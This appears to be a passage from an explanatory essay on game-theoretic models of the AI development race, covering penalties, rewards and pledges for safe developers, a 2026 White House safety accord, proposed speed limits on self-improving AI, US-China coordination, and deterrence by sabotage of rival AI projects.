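A conditionally safe developer, which copies its rival's last move, loses a short race because it falls behind before it can react. In a 100-step race against an unsafe developer that takes 1.5 steps a round, the conditional developer loses half a step in the first round and never makes it up. It has taken 99.5 steps when the unsafe developer finishes and collects the whole prize.

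In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat works because retaliation lowers the defector's payoff. In the AI race, a losing developer that copies the winner speeds up but barely lowers the winner's payoff. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) therefore let safe developers change a rival's speed.

### Penalties and rewards

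Their "punisher" always works safely, but after a rival's unsafe move it slows that rival down, at some cost to its own speed. A real company might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share research. Suppose first that both sides lose the same speed, a. The unsafe developer still wins, but more slowly, so its expected payoff falls from (1 − p)s to (1 − p)(s − a), in units of the prize per round. In a long enough race, the thresholds for private risk become

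- stable: p > 1 − 1/(2(s − a))
- risk-dominant: p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a)

| Speed that each side loses (s = 1.5) | Safety is stable above | Safety is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | Any risk | 0.33 |

In the last row, both developers stop and nobody wins. The dilemma zone disappears, because safety now prevails whenever it is better for all developers. The punisher gives up almost nothing by carrying out the threat, since it would have lost the race anyway.

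The middle rows are less convincing. In them, the unsafe developer still wins the whole prize, and the penalty matters only because the model counts earnings per round. If the size of the prize were all that mattered, a penalty would achieve nothing unless it stopped the unsafe developer or let the punisher overtake it.

To overtake an unsafe rival, a punisher must slow it by at least s − 1 more than it slows itself, where s is the rival's initial speed and the punisher's is 1. If s is 1.5, and the punisher gives up 0.3 while its rival loses 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. A lone punisher among unsafe developers then earns 0.7, more than they earn against one another at any private risk above about 7%.

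Han and colleagues warn that such cheap, powerful penalties can do harm. At a private risk of 0.2, developers earn more if they are all unsafe, yet punishers can still take over, which lowers developers' earnings by a sixth. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but they again count only the developers' earnings. If unsafe work also risked a disaster for everyone, the same penalty might be well worth the lost earnings.

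Punishers are also vulnerable to safe developers that never punish. Both earn the same when nobody is unsafe, so non-punishers can spread by chance, as Mice can among Retaliators. Unsafe developers can then return, and in the dilemma zone the three strategies tend to replace one another in a cycle.

Rewards have a different weakness. A "rewarder" slows itself down to speed up a safe rival. If the help adds 1 to the rival's speed and takes 0.5 from the helper's, two rewarders each move at 1.5, and the threshold for risk dominance falls from 0.78 to 0.67. Rewards improve on plain safety only if they add more speed than they take away, whereas a penalty can help even when it hurts both sides equally. A safe developer that accepts help without returning it also beats the helper to the prize, so rewarders stay rare, though they can still displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe ones displace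 them.

Rewards did not suppress risk-taking in the simulations where private risk was low. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows the risk and penalties when it is clearly high.

### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

A regulator that doesn't know the risk can also let developers choose whether to accept penalties. In Han and colleagues' 2021 paper on voluntary commitments, each pair of developers decides before a race whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that pledges and then cheats is slowed down, but one that refuses can be unsafe without punishment.

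The pledge works mainly because its supporters also work unsafely when a rival refuses to make it. A developer that always refuses then earns k/2 against everyone, where k = (1 − p)s and p is the private risk. Supporters earn the same against refusers but 1/2 against one another, minus the cost of making the pledge. If that cost is negligible, supporters do better whenever 1/2 exceeds k/2, which means a private risk above 0.33 when s = 1.5. At a risk of 0.6, unconditionally safe developers could not win however large their share, but two pledge supporters racing each other are enough to give caution an advantage.

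The pledge has developers decide whether to commit to safety before anyone gets ahead, whereas copying a rival's last move is a response that comes too late. The pledge also avoids over-regulation as the paper defines it, because developers do better by refusing it when the private risk is below 0.33. In the simulations, honest refusers dominated at low risk, supporters of the pledge that punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that were safe without any pledge dominated at high risk.

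The main danger is cheats, developers that break their safety pledges. Suppose an outside institution reduces a cheat's speed by 0.5, to that of a safe developer. The cheat still wins because it gained half a step before the penalty began, and its expected payoff is 1 − p, where p is the private risk. Cheating is therefore more profitable than keeping the pledge if p is below 0.5. A penalty of 1 would make the cheat lose the race. When developers do the punishing themselves, some may keep their pledges but leave the punishing to others, which again gives cheats a chance to succeed.

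The model also covers only races between two developers. With five laboratories in one race, a single refusal could release the other four from their promises, and they would then all be unsafe. If the danger is a disaster that harms everyone, this would be a poor way to pressure the one that refused.

### What "we slow if you slow" requires

A pledge of this kind is conditional restraint, an offer to slow down for as long as others do. To work, it needs a shared definition of slowing, a way to detect violations and a quick response to them. The 100-step race shows how much a delayed response matters. Suppose again that an institution punishes violators, so the safe developer keeps its full speed.

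| Rounds before the penalty begins | Loss of speed needed to make the cheat lose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1.25 |
| 67 | Too late, because the race is over |

A penalty that starts halfway through the race has to be about twice as large as one that starts after the first round. Delay is just as harmful when developers agree on a pace. If two developers agree to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed, the one that cheats gains half a month of progress every month and erases a three-month lead in six months. Inspectors who visited once a year would find out too late.

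A slowdown is hard to define, as Amodei and Lifland's disagreement over Anthropic's six-week delay showed. If each side could choose its own measure, both could claim to have slowed down while their research continued at almost full speed. Lifland therefore prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei leans more towards blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Inspectors could probably count chips more easily than they could agree on whether safety had kept up, but a limit on computing power does not stop researchers from finding better methods.

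In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes the laboratories' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't exploit it. Assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, so their position is closer to a trust dilemma, where good inspection could be enough. Martin also points to pressure from investors, who sold AI shares in the week after the September calls for a slowdown. If a company lost more on the stock market by slowing down than it gained in safety, assurance about its rivals would not be enough, and it would take a penalty or a law to make the company slow down.

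### The White House Accord

The most prominent American agreement so far does not ask anyone to slow down. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

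- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The Accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

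The companies have agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

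In the 2021 model's terms, the Accord is a pledge with no set penalty for breaking it. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a developer's public reputation could serve as a penalty. Breaking a promise to a president might be embarrassing enough to matter. This only works if outsiders learn about the breach, but each company hires its own auditor.

The Accord may be more useful as preparation for a stronger agreement. Auditors who know a company's systems could later check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could produce a shared definition of slowing down.

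### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's proposed law would directly limit how fast companies develop AI. In his second essay, he outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build later ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

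Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days, though it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they depend on the generous assumption that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

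If a law slowed every US company by the same proportion, none would lose ground to another. But if Chinese developers didn't wait, a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of a 6–12 month lead. Enforcing the speed limit would also depend on Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators inside the companies, because outsiders can't see which model is helping with research.

Critics object that a leading company has an interest in slowing its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Terry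 (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

Whether the charge is right depends on the rule. A law that held every company to the same growth rate would favour the leader by preserving existing shares. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company a larger fraction of its revenue. But a waiting period that applied only to models more capable than any before them could shrink the leader's advantage, because the leader would have to wait while followers used their weaker models freely. Lawmakers could therefore accept Amodei's argument for pacing without leaving the design of the rules to Anthropic.

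### An agreement with China

Amodei's plan also calls for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help stop a false rumour from causing a panic, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Neither the Chinese nor the US government supported a slowdown when the idea became prominent in September. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way.

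China has reason to distrust the proposal. Amodei's first essay described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, and his plan would keep the export controls that hold Chinese developers back. If both countries slowed to the same pace, the American lead would last as long as the agreement did. If China expects to catch up, it would be giving up that chance, so it might demand something in return, such as access to chips. But more chips would make it easier for China to catch up if the deal collapsed, so the United States would hesitate to offer them.

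Fear of a shared disaster could still make a deal worthwhile for China, as it can for the states in Roussel and colleagues' model. China would be more likely to agree if it believed that the danger was real and that an American lead would not be permanent.

Public pressure might also make governments more willing to restrain AI development. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Until governments accept such an agreement, a cautious state has to protect itself in other ways.

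### When defence can replace speed

A state that falls behind can keep what it has if an attacker would lose too much trying to take it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if both sides add troops, an invader benefits while the defender can't cover its whole border, but once the defender has enough troops, it can close the gaps.

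They applied the same idea to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed.

| Chance that the defender finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the attacker searches equally hard | Usable flaws if it searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 17 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
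| 99% | 1 | 1 |

The attacker benefits as both sides go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 50%, but further improvement benefits the defender. Once the defender finds 90% of the flaws, an attacker gains almost nothing by searching twice as hard. A cautious state with thorough defences might therefore be safe from a somewhat faster rival.

This is only partly reassuring, because a single flaw can be enough for a successful attack, and defenders who find a flaw still have to repair it on every machine. A much more capable AI might also find kinds of flaws that the defender's AI would miss however long it searched. And AI could make software easier to defend while making attacks with biological weapons easier.

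### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more aggressive kind of protection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. It might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this, none would bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and thought it already described relations between the great powers.

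The threat resembles the penalty in the race model that stops both developers. To see when it would deter a state, suppose that success would bring a gain G, that sabotage would cost the state L, and that q is the probability that rivals notice the bid and stop it in time. The bid is a bad gamble when

q > G / (G + L)

If the state would lose as much from sabotage as it would gain from success, the chance that rivals stop the project, q, has to exceed one half to deter the state. If it would lose only a data centre worth a fifth of the gain, q has to exceed 83%. If rivals had an 80% chance of noticing the project, and then an 80% chance of stopping it, q would be only 64%. Nuclear retaliation deters even if it comes after the attack, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds.

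Detection is therefore a central point of dispute. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to judge how close a rival was. Spies and satellites can find large data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid, and agencies would detect a real bid 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not making a bid.

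The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. A state whose data centre was destroyed might retaliate, or hide its next project underground, where it would be harder to watch. In the race model, the punisher had nothing to lose by stopping its rival, but a state that started a war with a nuclear power could lose far more than a race. A threat of sabotage is believable only if the state making it thinks a rival's dominance would be about as bad as that war.

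Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states make clear which projects would provoke which response, and build data centres away from cities. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the limits would have to apply well before a project came close to success, so that rivals had time to act. But earlier limits cover more harmless research, which makes false alarms more likely. Inspections could reduce false alarms, and states that had agreed to them would already have much of what they needed for a slowdown agreement.

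Sabotage also differs from the penalties in the race model, which applied only to unsafe developers, because a state that fears domination has reason to sabotage a careful leader too. The threat of sabotage could keep a cautious state from being left behind, but would not reward its caution.
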